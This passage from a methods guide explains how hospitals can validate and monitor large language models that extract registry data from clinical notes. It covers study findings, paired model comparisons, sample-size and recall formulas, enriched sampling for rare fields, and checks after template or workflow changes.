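In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) show how a team can decide in advance which fields need the most checking. They tested two proprietary Claude models on questions from US heart registries. Before seeing any model output, two experienced abstractors answered the questions and sorted them into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required.

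The main test covered 232 questions and 25 patients. Average accuracy was 96 percent on questions about medicines and events, but 62 percent on those about timing. The models identified diabetes and high blood pressure perfectly, but got the arrival time right for 20 percent of patients and the reason for the heart procedure for 12 percent. The difficult questions often required reconciling several documents.

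Sorting the questions into categories would be useful at a new hospital, but the exact percentages may differ there. The timing category had only four questions with enough answers to analyse. If two of them were arrival and discharge times, at 20 and 60 percent, the other two averaged about 84 percent. The team also gave the harder questions to the stronger model, so the gap between harder and easier questions might have been wider if one model had answered them all.

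The prompt told the models to decline to answer when they were not confident, but they did so on only 4.9 percent of timing questions. A hospital should therefore not assume that a model will flag its doubtful answers for review.

Matheson and colleagues argue that the hard questions had correct answers because the two abstractors agreed about 98 percent of the time. But that figure covers all the questions, and the team did not record agreement for each category. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study. The two participating hospitals used different registries, so the study did not test whether accuracy on the same questions carries over from one hospital to the other.

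### Tests for each kind of change

What a team has to run depends on what is changing.

| Change | What to run | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| New site | The old configuration, unchanged, on a random sample of local notes | Each kind of error with its rate at the original site |
| New model or new version | The old and new models on the same notes | The notes on which their answers differ |
| New site and new model | Both models on both sites' notes | All four combinations |
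| Edited prompt | The old and new prompts on notes that nobody used when editing | Errors removed and errors added |

At a new site, the first run should use the old configuration unchanged, including the software settings. If the local team improves the prompt first, it can't tell whether the original result carried over. After this run, staff can sort the errors by field and kind and count how often each hazard occurs. This shows whether the hazard is more common at the new site or the model handles it worse.

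The people who label the notes should not see the model's answers. In one study that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, the researchers created the reference answers by comparing GPT-4o's answers with one person's and having a physician settle the differences. GPT-4o scored 96.1 percent against those reference answers. If GPT-4o and the person made the same mistake, it became the reference answer, and any other model that gave the right value would be marked wrong. The method may therefore have favoured GPT-4o over the open-weight Llama models in the same study.

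When the model changes, running the old and new models on the same notes makes the comparison much more sensitive. For example, a team could check one field in the same 500 notes for both models.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 420 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 38 |

The old model scores 90.0 percent and the new one 86.4 percent. If b is the number of notes that only the old model got right, c is the number that only the new model got right, and n is the total, then:

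difference = (b − c) ÷ n

margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The new model is 3.6 points worse, with a likely range of 1.1 to 6.1. If each model had run on a separate sample of 500 notes, the same scores would have given a range of −0.4 to 7.6, and the team could not have ruled out that the models were equally good.

The difference in accuracy between the two models comes entirely from the 42 notes that only one model got right. A team can therefore compare two models by checking only the notes on which their answers differ. It still needs a fully labelled sample to learn how accurate either model is, because both may make the same mistakes. Agreement between different prompts can help a team choose which fields to label first, but it cannot replace the labels.

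If the site and the model both change, testing only the new combination shows whether it is good enough but not why it fails. Estimating a missing result from the others is risky, as results from the two Qwen models at the opioid clinics showed. Running the new model on the original site's labelled notes requires no new labels. If those notes cannot leave the original hospital, its staff can run the model there and share the error counts.

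The team also has to retest its filters on the new model's output, counting both the errors they catch and the correct values they remove. An accurate model may make only a few errors to test them on. If it makes 20 errors in the sample and the filters catch 18, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

After any change to the prompt, the team needs to test it on notes it has not yet used. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 85 percent and a team tries each on 100 notes. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 92 percent on average, by luck alone. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same notes, so luck usually inflates the best score by less than this, but it still inflates it. A team that expects three rounds of editing could set aside three test samples at the start.

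### How many notes to check

If a team finds no errors in n independent checks, the highest error rate that is still plausible is about 3/n. This comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a clean result became unlikely, meaning a chance below 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 300 checks of a field, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a hospital that processes 50,000 notes a year would store about 500 wrong values in that field.

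Those 300 checks also have to include enough notes where the error could occur. If a field has a value in only 2 percent of notes, 300 random notes will contain about six values. The other 294 or so can show that the model rarely invents a value, but finding no omissions in six notes is compatible with an omission rate of up to 39 percent.

For recall, the useful sample size is the number of true cases. If a model finds 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90 percent. The Wilson method gives a likely range for the true value:

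range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is 79 to 96 percent. Finding 450 of 500 cases would narrow it to 87 to 92 percent. Fifty cases are therefore enough to detect a large drop in recall, but not a drop of a few percentage points.

Several notes from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. The usual adjustment is:

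effective sample = number of notes ÷ [1 + (notes per patient − 1) × r]

Here r measures how similar one patient's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Clinic E in the opioid study had 426 annotated records from 27 patients. If r were 0.5, those records would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

### Enriched samples for rare fields

If a field appears in 2 percent of notes, a team would need to read about 2,500 random notes to find 50 cases on average, and about 3,100 to be 95 percent sure of finding at least 50. Enriched sampling reduces the reading by oversampling notes that are likely to contain the field.

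Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes. The "likely" group contains the 600 notes that the model flagged or a keyword search found. The other 9,400 are in the "unlikely" group. Staff read half of the likely notes and one in 20 of the unlikely ones.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 600 | 9,400 |
| Notes read | 300 | 470 |
| True cases in the notes read | 90 | 1 |
| Cases the model found | 81 | 0 |
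| Notes that each one represents | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated true cases overall | 180 | 20 |
| Estimated cases the model found | 162 | 0 |

The unweighted counts from the notes that staff read give a recall of 81/91, or 89 percent. This is too high because the sample contains a far larger share of easy cases than the hospital's notes do. The team corrects for this by weighting each sampled note by the number of hospital notes it represents, which gives a recall of 162 ÷ (180 + 20), or 81 percent. Precision needs the same correction if staff sampled different groups of flagged notes at different rates.

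The enriched sample of 770 notes contains 91 cases, but a single missed case among the unlikely notes lowers the estimated recall by 9 points. If reviewers find one case in 470 unlikely notes, the whole unlikely group could contain anywhere from almost none to about 110, so recall could be between 56 and 90 percent. If recall matters most, the team should spend more of its time reading unlikely notes.

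The likely group should not be selected only by the model under test, because then every case the model missed would be in the unlikely group. Diagnosis codes, keyword searches and a second model can identify some of those missed cases, provided the codes and keywords suit the site.

### Monitoring after adoption

A model that performed well in local validation can become less accurate when clinicians begin to write notes differently. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73 percent of US hospitals were using AI in 2025 to draft notes from recordings of visits. The survey did not examine how this changed the notes, but an AI-drafted note may well differ from a typed one in length, wording and what it leaves out. A hospital that validated an extraction system on typed notes needs to test it again when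 clinicians start using such a tool.

A new template, a change of record software or a revised code list should also prompt a test. The team can sample notes from just after the change instead of waiting for the next routine check. Some warning signs can be detected without labels, such as a sudden rise in blank fields, invalid outputs, note length or the share of patients with a particular finding. These signs can have harmless causes, so someone still has to read the notes.

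Routine monthly samples need to be large enough to detect a realistic change, such as the error rate doubling from 5 to 10 percent. The team would investigate whenever a sample has unusually many errors.

| Notes checked each month | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm at 5% | Chance of detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 4% | 38% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 4% | 86% |

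If the team checked 50 notes a month, it would take between two and three months on average to notice the change. A small clinic may be unable to check more than that, but it can choose which notes to check. After a template change, 50 notes that use the new template are more informative than 50 drawn from the whole clinic.
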